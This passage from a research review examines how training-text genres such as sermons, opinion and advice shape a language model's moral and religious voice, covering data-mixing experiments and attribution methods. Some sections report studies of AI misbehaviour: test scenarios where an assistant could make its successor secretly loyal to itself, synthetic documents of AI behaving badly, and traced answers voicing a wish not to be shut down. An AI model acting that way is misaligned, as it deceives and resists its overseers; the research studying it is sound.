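| Interactive Discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News (a subregister) | 41.8% |
| Informational Persuasion, including advertisements | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

Opinion came fourth, which surprised the researchers. It led how-to instructions by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the two are tied. It did especially well on Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations, and on two tests of common sense. Informational Persuasion did poorly on every benchmark and scored below random guessing on the harder of two sets of science questions.

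A second set of models better fits the definition of a genre's effect. One trained on 100 billion tokens, split equally among how-to pages, descriptions, and pages that both instruct and inform, and averaged 46.6%. Another trained on the same mixture with a quarter of the tokens, about 25 billion, replaced by Opinion, and averaged 47.5%, which is 0.9 points higher. Adding forum discussions as well lowered the average to 46.4%. The team trained only one model on each dataset, so some of these differences may be luck.

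All of these scores measure capability. Picking the right ending for a story about two friends shows that a model can predict how people behave, but doesn't show how it would say they should behave. The results give developers a reason to keep the Opinion register, which contains sermons, and to discard advertisements. However, Opinion also contains reviews and political blogs, and any of these could account for the gain.

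Researchers could take a first measurement of voice without new training by giving each of the same models the opening "My brother has asked me for money again" and comparing how much they moralize. Myntti and colleagues planned to use the models in further research. If the Opinion model moralized no more than the one trained on descriptions, it would seem unlikely that a much smaller share of opinion text affects the voice of a model trained on all kinds of text.

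### Asserting and describing

*Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on style. Brazilek and Dunn asked which features of animal-welfare writing change a model's position on animal welfare. They built 1,000 pairs of passages, with each passage about 140 characters long. The passages in each pair describe the same situation and are meant to differ in one of ten features, such as emotion words or hedging. Each feature has 100 pairs on 100 topics, from slaughterhouse audits to pets.

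For each feature, they trained one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that have the feature and another on the 100 that lack it. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They did this with five random seeds on two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, which is roughly seven times larger, for 200 training runs in total. Each run used about 14,000 characters of text, or perhaps 3,500 tokens.

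The test had 50 questions, each with two ready-made answers. One answer favors the animals, while the other acknowledges the concern and reaches a different conclusion, for example that the trade-off is acceptable. The two use nearly the same animal-related words, so a model cannot favor the first just because its training made those words more familiar. The score for each model is:

preference = average log-probability per token of the answer favoring animals − average log-probability per token of the other answer

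The effect of a feature is the preference after training on passages with it, minus the preference after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Effect on Llama 1B | Effect on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary ("cruelty", "moral duty") | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words ("trembling, frightened") | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
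| Evaluation ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Story structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Immediacy ("right now") | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

An effect of 0.174 means that the answer favoring animals becomes about 19% more likely per token, relative to the other answer. Moralized and evaluative passages moved Llama toward that answer, while concrete description moved it away. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from training text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene.

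Before any of this training, both models favored the animals on 48 of the 50 questions, with preferences of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Most of the Llama runs ended below 0.774. Passages with emotion words lowered Llama's preference to 0.656 and passages without them lowered it to 0.485, so the "positive" effect of emotion words was only a smaller drop. Llama rose above its starting point only when the passages included moral vocabulary, evaluation or severe harm, or when they left out hedging.

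Mistral's results for moral vocabulary look different. The moralized passages raised its preference by 0.159 to 0.753, so by subtraction the neutral versions must have raised it to 0.680. More than half of the gain therefore came from passages with no moral vocabulary. In this larger model, training on descriptions of animals in trouble seems to have mattered at least as much as training on statements that neglecting them is wrong.

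### How far to trust the result

The paired passages do not always differ in only one feature. In one pair, the moralized passage gives cruelty as the reason to free a trapped animal, while the neutral passage gives obstruction and contamination. The reason differs as well as the vocabulary, so a model may have learned from the reason.

A more serious problem is that the test's answers differ in style. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the answers favoring animals tend to be slightly more declarative, and that the others contain more concessions. A model trained on confident sentences might therefore prefer the answers favoring animals for their style alone. That could explain the results for certainty and hedging without any change of stance. It would also explain why certainty had the largest effect on Llama, even though the passages in the printed example are certain or uncertain about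 sensor readings rather than anything moral. The results for moral vocabulary and severe harm are harder to explain this way.

The statistics are stronger for Llama than for Mistral. With ten features to test, a cautious threshold for significance is 0.05 / 10, or 0.005. All nine reported Llama effects meet it, but three Mistral effects do not: moral vocabulary (p = 0.049), story structure (0.02) and hedging (0.009). The five seeds reused the same passages and questions. They show that the results don't depend on random variation in training, but new passages about the same features could still give different results.

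In an earlier version of the experiment, Brazilek and Dunn measured how well the trained models predicted questions about animal welfare, and found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. Those effects almost disappeared when they rewrote the passages so that both versions contained nearly the same animal-related words. A similar test of religious voice could mislead, because a model trained on sermons would become better at predicting words such as "grace" and "sin" whether or not it had adopted the preacher's outlook.

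### What this implies for sermons and persuasion

If the findings carry over, a sermon should shift a model's stance more than an encyclopedia entry of the same length. Preachers name duties and wrongs, speak with certainty, appeal to emotion and call for an immediate decision. They also tell stories, which had a positive effect in both models. Advice columnists often hedge ("you might want to talk to her first"), which would weaken any stance they take. Advertisements are confident, full of praise and urgent, but their position is usually that someone should buy something. Whether a model would generalize from that to a moral stance is unknown.

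The FineWeb-Edu filter raises religion's share of the corpus but appears to favor reference and academic writing. If a model's religious stance depends more on whether its training text asserts religious claims than on the text's topic, this filter could increase the share of religious text and still weaken the model's religious stance.

Brazilek and Dunn cite research in which absorption in a concrete story changed more human readers' minds than direct argument did. Sensory detail had the opposite effect on their models. A vivid parable might therefore influence a model less than it would a congregation, and a blunt list of duties might influence it more.

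The experiment doesn't show whether any of this would affect unprompted answers. Every test question was about animals, and the models only had to rank two answers, not write one. A model could learn from sermons that debt is shameful, rank answers about debt accordingly, and still reply to a question about a brother's loan with a list of practical steps. The passages were also the last thing the models trained on, and Brazilek and Dunn say it is an open question whether the effects hold for pretraining on trillions of tokens.

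### Text about how AI behaves

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining corpus itself to test whether training on text about AI systems behaving badly makes a model behave worse. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

There were four versions:

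- The baseline used the corpus as it was.
- The filtered version left out documents about AI, along with unflattering ones about other intelligent machines and creatures. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the team filled the gap by repeating documents from the rest.
- Another version added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, amounting to about 1% of the tokens.
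- The last added the same amount of text in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

The test consists of 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions. In one scenario, it can make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios, with about 2,800 documents per scenario for each kind of behavior. The other 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents. The figures below are the percentages of bad choices by the base models.

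| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Removing unwanted text, nearly a tenth of the corpus, lowered bad choices by 14 points in the first group of scenarios, while adding 1% of text about good behavior lowered them by 36 points. The gain carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover, which suggests that the model had learned a general expectation about how AI assistants act. The harm from the bad examples did not carry over to those scenarios.

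Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The difference from pretraining remained. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about good behavior chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

The model trained on text about bad behavior made more bad choices than the baseline before post-training but, unexpectedly, fewer afterward. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. By the same logic, a corpus heavy in moralizing sermons could lead to an assistant that moralizes less.

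The team also tried adding the documents about good behavior only during midtraining, or only in the final billion tokens, where they made up half the text. Adding them late changed the base models more than spreading them throughout training. After post-training, the order was less clear. The model that had the documents throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one that had them only at the end, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The effect of sermons may therefore depend on when they appear in training as well as on their share of the data.

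These results have several limitations. The researchers trained only one seed per version, though differences of 25 and 36 points are probably too large to be noise. The models chose between two written options and took no real action. Only about 150,000 of the 2.15 million post-training conversations concerned safety, and those dealt mostly with misuse by users, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the behavior in the test. Post-training aimed at that behavior might have left less of the difference. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model trained on compassionate text about animals kept far more of that compassion after post-training on programming than after post-training on general helpfulness, a gap of 32 percentage points on questions in English.

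The documents Tice and colleagues used differ from religious and moral text mainly in whom they describe. They were about AI assistants, and the models were tested in the role of an AI assistant. A sermon describes how people should live, so there is no particular reason to expect a model to apply it to the character it plays in a chat. The closest equivalent to the study's documents would be stories in which an AI assistant prays with a grieving user or recommends a priest. Training on such stories might change the default voice a great deal, but it would show little about the effect of ordinary sermons.

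### Models trained only on old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, drawn only from books and newspapers from before 1931. Its training text therefore contains no modern advice blogs, wellness advertisements or chatbot transcripts.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared the moral judgments of a model trained on older text with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her, and had each model supply a verdict and a reason. The models took opposite sides on ten of twelve topics. The model trained on older text called spanking "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse" and marriage between races "unsuccessful".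 Its reasons in the printed examples concern deterrence, punishment and social harmony, and none mentions God.

Ten out of twelve overstates how much the two models differ on morality in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested topics. The models also differ in size and post-training, not only in training text. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers forced it to pick one. They say in one appendix that the historical model had no instruction tuning and in another that it did, so it is unclear whether its judgments came from a base model. When they compared eight of its verdicts with the oldest available polls, five matched, but those polls date from after the model's cutoff.

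Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation, which allows a much better comparison. The twin can be downloaded from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. Published comparisons of the two models cover knowledge, language and arithmetic. Nobody seems to have compared their moral judgments, although Yakura and colleagues recommend the twin for a closer version of their own experiment. Giving both base models the same twelve sentences would take little more than an afternoon.

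Other projects report that models trained on historical text reproduce the attitudes of the period, but they don't measure this. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) states that models trained on text from before a fixed date reproduce the normative judgments of the time more reliably. The developers of *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, warn that it reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

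*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, while the larger one wrote what looked like a demographic analysis, with invented and contradictory figures. Given a neutral opening from a news report, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, but they illustrate why prejudice in response to a prompt that names the subject is weak evidence about a model's default voice.

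Post-training can bring modern attitudes back. Levine and colleagues first taught their model to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books, then used a modern Claude model to judge its replies. After this training, a smaller version of the model wrote in lists, as present-day chatbots often do. If the chat version gives prim advice about marriage, that could come from the etiquette manuals as easily as from the 260 billion tokens of pretraining text.

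Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions, allowing only replies built from words in a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words. Some of their sample dialogues come from catechisms, which teach doctrine through questions and answers, so a little religious instruction entered the post-training. Their tests cover general ability and knowledge of events, not moral views.

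Even a perfect comparison between old and modern text would not isolate the effect of one genre, because old corpora also differ from the web in date, topic and scanning errors. If a model trained on old text produces text disapproving of divorce, it might have learned this from sermons, novels, newspapers or court reports.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would use the same corpus and model size as Tice and colleagues and measure the model's default moral and religious voice. The table gives approximate amounts for 500 billion tokens of DCLM text. All but the first and last rows assume that topic and format are independent.

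| Text to remove | Share | Tokens | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages about religion | 5.6% | 28 billion | Pages on other topics |
| Religious blogs and transcripts | 1.7% | 9 billion | Reference articles about religion |
| Personal advice | 1.4% | 7 billion | Other pages about family and relationships |
| Product pages, spam and advertisements | 4.2% | 21 billion | Pages in other formats |

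The row for religious blogs and transcripts is the most informative because it changes the genre and keeps the topic. The full DCLM has enough replacement text to avoid repeating pages, since well over 10 billion of its several trillion tokens should be reference articles on religion. A classifier trained on CORE, the register scheme with categories for religious blogs or sermons and for advice, could find sermons on debt that a topic label misses.

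Two more versions would make the results easier to interpret. One would replace 28 billion tokens on an unrelated subject, such as sports, to show how much replacing any text of that size changes the voice. The other would add 5 billion tokens of sermons, since Tice and colleagues found that adding text had a larger effect than removing it.

The unaltered corpus brings the total to seven versions. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common AI-training processor, for each large model, so training all seven versions at that size with eight seeds each would take more than a million hours. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model like those of Myntti and colleagues, with 1.71 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, therefore needs about a twenty-second as much, and all 56 runs would take roughly 50,000 hours. The experimenter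 could then test the largest effects again in a few large models.

Each model would answer the 150 everyday questions from the AllFaith benchmark, first as a base model and again after identical post-training. One answer per question is too few, because at a mention rate of 8% the standard error for a single model would be about 2.2 percentage points. Collecting 100 answers to each question would reduce it to 0.2. To measure stance as well as vocabulary, the test should include pairs of replies that use the same words, one treating a brother's debt as a moral failing and the other as a cash-flow problem.

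A cheaper version could use old books. Luo and colleagues drew 97.7% of their 54 billion tokens from Harvard's Institutional Books, whose volumes are already classified by subject. If the class for philosophy, psychology and religion makes up the same share of their selection as of the whole collection, leaving it out would remove about 6 billion tokens. Training for the same length on the remaining text would take about 2.9 passes through the books instead of 2.6. The class is too broad to isolate the effect of sermons, and the model would sound like a writer from 1913, but the experiment would show whether a model trained without books on religion and philosophy still sounds pious.

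## Tracing answers back to training text

Retraining is the most direct way to learn how a genre affects a model, but it takes a lot of compute. Attribution instead estimates which training texts contributed to an answer the model has already given. Some methods search the corpus for wording that also appears in the answer. Others estimate how the answer's probability would change if the model had trained on a little more or less of a particular document. Researchers have used these methods to trace moral reasoning, grammar, facts and writing style, but apparently not religious voice.

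### Matching exact words

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the full training data of the institute's OLMo models for phrases that also appear in an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every span of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A span can't run past a full stop or line break, can't start or end partway through a word, and doesn't count if it lies inside a longer match.
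2. Keep only the most distinctive spans.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard search score that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

The training data of the largest model, OLMo-2-32B, contains 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many to scan for each answer. The tool therefore uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, because the closest match is always next to where the phrase would go. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

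To measure how distinctive a span is, the tool multiplies the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and it keeps the spans with the lowest products. A span of five common tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus gives 10⁻¹⁰, while a span of three rare tokens that each make up 0.001% gives 10⁻¹⁵, so the tool would keep the shorter span. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up.

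Matching only finds shared wording. Paul's first letter to the Corinthians says that love "keeps no record of wrongs". A model that tells a user to stop keeping score with a brother may have learned this from many sermons on that verse, but the advice shares no distinctive phrase with the verse. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports the same weakness for code. When the researchers renamed the variables in a program, OLMoTrace found only short fragments that many files share, and it often failed to rank the true source first.

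The matched text may also have had no effect on the answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a Tolkien-style story, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to hobbit fan fiction. The model could have learned the phrase from that page, other pages or the film. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

### Moral reasoning in six languages

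*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026) is the largest study to trace moral reasoning. It tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had to reason step by step and then judge whether an action was acceptable. Two of the four benchmarks came from English and one from Chinese. Native speakers of each language supplied the judgments for the fourth.

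The models' verdicts varied considerably with language. In one scenario, a person stopped exercising because their trainer was taking a break after overworking. One model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic. On the benchmark with native judgments, average agreement with people (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

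The reasoning varied less. Farid and colleagues studied the explanations of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and had Llama-3.3-70B score how much each relied on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, had the largest share in five languages, at 0.38 to 0.56 of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, had the largest share, at 0.38. Divine command theory, which holds that actions are right because God commands them, scored 0.03 or less in every language.

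This fits the secular tone that other tests have found, but it is limited evidence about default voice. The prompts asked for a moral verdict, and parts of one benchmark are built around utilitarianism and deontology, which encourages the model to use those terms. Religious influence could also be present in other forms, since an explanation that urges forgiveness or respect for parents could be strongly influenced by sermons and still count as care ethics or deontology.

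Only one expert checked Llama's scores, by scoring 40 explanations. The expert's scores differed from Llama's by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, both larger than the divine-command score. Those averages cover all ten frameworks, so the error may be much smaller for a framework that rarely comes up.

To trace the reasoning, Farid and colleagues switched to OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public. The divine-command figure and the tracing results therefore describe different models. They traced 26,382 English answers, using OLMoTrace's settings, and found that:

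- More than 90% of the matched documents came from DCLM, the filtered web crawl.
- 96.4% came from pretraining data, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training.
- About 3.1% of the tokens in the answers overlapped word for word with the matched training text.
- Of the overlapping tokens, 86% were in the step-by-step reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the verdict.

The model's right and wrong answers overlapped equally with the training data. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from many texts instead of reproducing memorized moral judgments. That seems likely, since copying whole judgments should produce long matches that include the verdict.

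The 3.1% includes only the spans that survive the filter for distinctiveness, so it doesn't measure how original the answers are. A 450-token answer can keep at most 23 spans, however many it shares with the corpus. The same limit applies to right and wrong answers, which may partly explain why they look alike. Running human-written explanations through the same steps would show whether 3.1% is low.

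### Comparing matches with the size of the source

According to the OLMo 2 technical report, the web dataset DCLM supplies about 95% of the model's pretraining tokens, roughly 3.7 trillion out of 3.9 trillion. Most of the documents would therefore have come from DCLM even if OLMoTrace had picked them at random, so the 90% figure doesn't show that the model's moral reasoning comes from the web rather than from books or academic papers.

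A better measure is lift:

lift = share of the matched documents ÷ share of the corpus

A lift of 1 means that a source appears exactly as often as you would expect from its size. DCLM's lift is close to 1, so we can learn almost nothing about moral reasoning from its dominance.

Lift is also linked to the mixture formula from the first section. By Bayes' rule, a source's lift equals the probability of a match in its text divided by the probability of a match in the whole corpus. In the invented example about the brother, advice columns have a lift of 25 (25% ÷ 1%) and advertisements have a lift of 2.5 (25% ÷ 10%), so a page of advice matters ten times as much as a page of advertising.

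Liu and colleagues list the size of each training stage, so it is possible to calculate lift for the stages in the moral-reasoning study.

| Stage | Share of tokens | Share of matched documents | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 99.2% | 96.4% | 0.97 |
| Midtraining | 0.74% | 0.8% | 1.1 |
| Post-training | 0.035% | 2.8% | 81 |

Post-training text matched about 80 times as often as its share of tokens predicts, and about 52 times as often as its share of documents predicts. Looking only at the raw shares would suggest that post-training hardly matters.

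The high lift doesn't show that the model learned its morals in post-training. Farid and colleagues note that text from the later stages contains step-by-step explanations that resemble the answers in form. They also asked for answers in a fixed computer-readable format, and some matched spans are stock phrases such as "Step 1:" or instructions about that format.

DCLM is also less prominent among the most relevant documents. It supplied only 67% to 75% of those ranked highest for the English questions, a lift of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Academic papers and instruction data are much smaller sources but were often as relevant or more so. For answers in Russian, only 18% of the matched documents came from DCLM, probably in part because it is mostly English.

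### A pastor among the matches

Farid and colleagues sorted the matched documents by source, training stage, language and cultural region, but not by topic or genre, so their results can't show whether sermons or advice columns have a high lift. They also list the ten web pages that matched the English answers most often. Three are on one Christian pastor's blog, and the others include a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, a debate about utilitarianism and a post on the forum LessWrong.

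The pastor's three pages account for 30% of the matches in the top ten, but much of that total could come from a single post, which would make it weaker evidence of religious influence. Two of the pages have the same count, 8,159, and probably contain the same text. One is a post on whether abortion and the Holocaust are comparable, and the other is the archive page for the month in which it appeared. The third page collects the blog's posts on ethics and may include that post too.

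It is also unclear what the post contributed. The matched phrases may be names of ethical theories, which a pastor might explain to reject them. Word matching would count a criticism of utilitarianism as a source for a utilitarian answer. Farid and colleagues warn that frequent matches do not show that a website shaped the model's judgments.

### Estimating the effect of a document

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to estimate how much a single data point affects a result, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The aim is to estimate what would happen if the model trained again without one document. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

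influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. The other terms work as follows:

- ∇L(document) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It has one number per parameter, which measures how quickly the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move away from their trained values.
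- H⁻¹, the inverse of that table, converts the document's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move without the document. They move further in directions where the loss is flat, because little else in the corpus holds them in place.
- ∇L(answer) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the answer. The small ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

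The formula follows from the assumption that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradients of all *n* documents sum to zero. Removing one document leaves a total gradient of −∇L(document). To return it to zero, the parameters must shift by about H⁻¹∇L(document) / *n*. The loss on the answer then rises by the influence divided by *n*. The document therefore made the answer more probable if its influence is positive and less probable if it is negative.

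A model with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the answer's gradient is (1, 3), and the loss curves ten times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, so that H⁻¹ multiplies the two entries by 1 and 0.1. A sermon with gradient (2, 2) has an influence of 2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 2.6. An advice column with gradient (3, 0) has an influence of 3. Without the Hessian, the sermon would score 8 and the column still 3, so the sermon would rank first instead of the column.

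The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can compute its inverse, and researchers use approximations instead. GradSim leaves the Hessian out. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. To save more computation, researchers often score only a sample of the corpus.

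The assumptions are also doubtful. Developers usually stop training a large model before it reaches a minimum. The true effect of removing a document varies with the random seed, and for one document among billions, the effect may be smaller than that variation.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In some of the answers they studied, an AI assistant seemed to express its own values, such as a wish not to be shut down. The texts that most influenced these answers were often science fiction or discussions of AI with similar themes for the largest model, while for smaller models they tended to be texts that shared words with the answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was imitating characters in those texts, not planning. By analogy,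 a model might sound like a preacher because it was trained on stories about preachers as well as on sermons. But the researchers judged the texts by reading them and did not retrain the models without them.

### Whether influence scores find the right text

In a controlled test published in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences containing a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the property, the sentences must have taught it. The researchers then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the property.

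| Property | Best share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of | 35% |

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, though, only 19% of the top sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned both halves, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. Similarly, a search for texts that led a model to recommend prayer to a grieving user might mostly return pages that mention only prayer or only grief.

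To compute these scores, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each document's influence on the incorrect version of a sentence from its influence on the correct version. Without this subtraction, the scores did not pick out the right text for "himself" and "anymore". A study of religious voice would need the same kind of comparison, between a reply with a religious framing and an otherwise identical reply without one.

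Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, retrained models without the text that influence functions had picked out. They studied 15 grammatical constructions in five small models trained on Wikipedia. For each construction, they found the 60,000 most influential sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) among those that did not contain it. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing similar sentences chosen at random, for every construction and in every model. The median difference was 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones.

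So influence scores can identify influential text that lacks the property being studied. Dai and colleagues also calculated lift, which they call enrichment. Sentences containing the construction had a high lift, but they never made up more than 34.1% of the most influential text. If religious voice works the same way, sermons could have a high lift and still make up only a minority of the most influential text. Obituaries, recovery memoirs and letters between relatives might supply much of the rest.

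Voice is closer to style than to grammar or fact. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested style attribution in a small model trained on 2 million tokens of old books. They adjusted the model to make a generated passage more likely and, separately, less likely, then ranked the training passages by how much their loss differed between the two versions. To check the results, they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed.

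With the top 20 passages, the probability changed by 471% for Berdoz and colleagues' method, 104% for word matching and 43% for random passages. With only the top passage, the changes were much closer, at 98%, 76% and 43%. They infer that many passages together shape a style, whereas a fact may come from one. On a model trained on Wikipedia, word matching was better than their method at finding the single most influential passage. If this holds for large models, OLMoTrace is much better suited to finding where a model learned a Bible quotation than to explaining why it sounds like a preacher.

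Different methods also disagree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

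Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it passed 65% only for word matching paired with embeddings. In 60 comparisons examined closely, word matching often responded to repeated prompt templates, while the other methods grouped examples by how the reply behaved. These results come from fine-tuning data, and pretraining data could differ. Still, it would be normal for OLMoTrace and an influence function to point to different sources for the same moral answer. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could exploit the disagreement by choosing whichever method supports their preferred claim.

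### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

An influence score for a single answer reflects everything in it, including its subject, length and phrasing. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a paper from February 2026, trace a trait instead. They start with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait, such as the persona vectors described earlier. If *v* is the direction and *a* is the model's activity as it processes the answer, the strength of the trait is *v* · *a*, and the formula becomes:

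influence on the trait = −∇(*v* · *a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

The minus sign is there because a document that supports the trait raises the trait's strength, but a document that supports an answer lowers the answer's loss.

In one example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge, along with remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", pointed to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Ordinary influence functions might have the same problem with a model's reply about a brother's debt, and mostly find pages about loans.

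To test Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four datasets of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. On all four datasets, this reduced the "evil" trait more than removing the examples picked by ordinary influence functions. Training on a full dataset of insecure code gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the examples Concept Influence scored highest gave a score roughly ten times as high.

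A much faster method measures how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. It gave the best results on a real set of assistant conversations, but it sometimes failed completely when the training examples looked nothing like the trait, as with mathematical mistakes that made a model more "evil". A similar method for religious voice would probably find sermons easily but could miss less obvious sources.

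All of these tests used fine-tuning data and covered traits such as evil and sycophancy. It is unknown whether the method works for religious framing, or for text scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens.

### What tracing a religious voice would require

In the closest precedent, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to trace the social reasoning performance of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model to its pretraining corpus. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an interactive version of the results, they divided the corpus into 576 cells, one for each pairing of topic and format, such as religious personal blogs, and averaged the influence of the documents in each cell.

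To check the results, the team made the model forget text from topics with high scores. According to the summary on the website of MATS, a research fellowship program, forgetting literature, for example, lowered the model's score on the Social IQa benchmark more than forgetting random text from the same topic. Forgetting also had selective effects in two other open models, but the map of influential topics differed by corpus. A map of religious voice for Olmo 3 may therefore not apply to another company's model.

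Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes social reasoning as including everyday moral choices. But Social IQa doesn't measure voice. To study that, researchers could keep the same cells and replace the benchmark questions with pairs of replies. In one pair, both replies might give the same advice about a brother's loan, but one suggests talking to a pastor and the other a counselor. The score for each document would be:

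influence on the religious reply − influence on the secular reply

The main thing to explain is why assistants seldom mention religion in everyday advice. Word matching cannot explain this because it can only trace words that the model wrote. Influence scores can be negative, so they could identify documents that make a religious reply less likely, which might include therapy blogs, encyclopedia entries on religion or example conversations from post-training.

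If two paired replies differ only in the word "pastor", the scores may just identify pages that contain that word. Some pairs should therefore use secular language throughout and differ only in stance, like the replies about debt proposed for the retraining experiment. Building a trait direction from many such pairs would further reduce the dependence on particular words.

The cells would need finer labels too, because the topic and format scheme has no category for sermons or moral advice.

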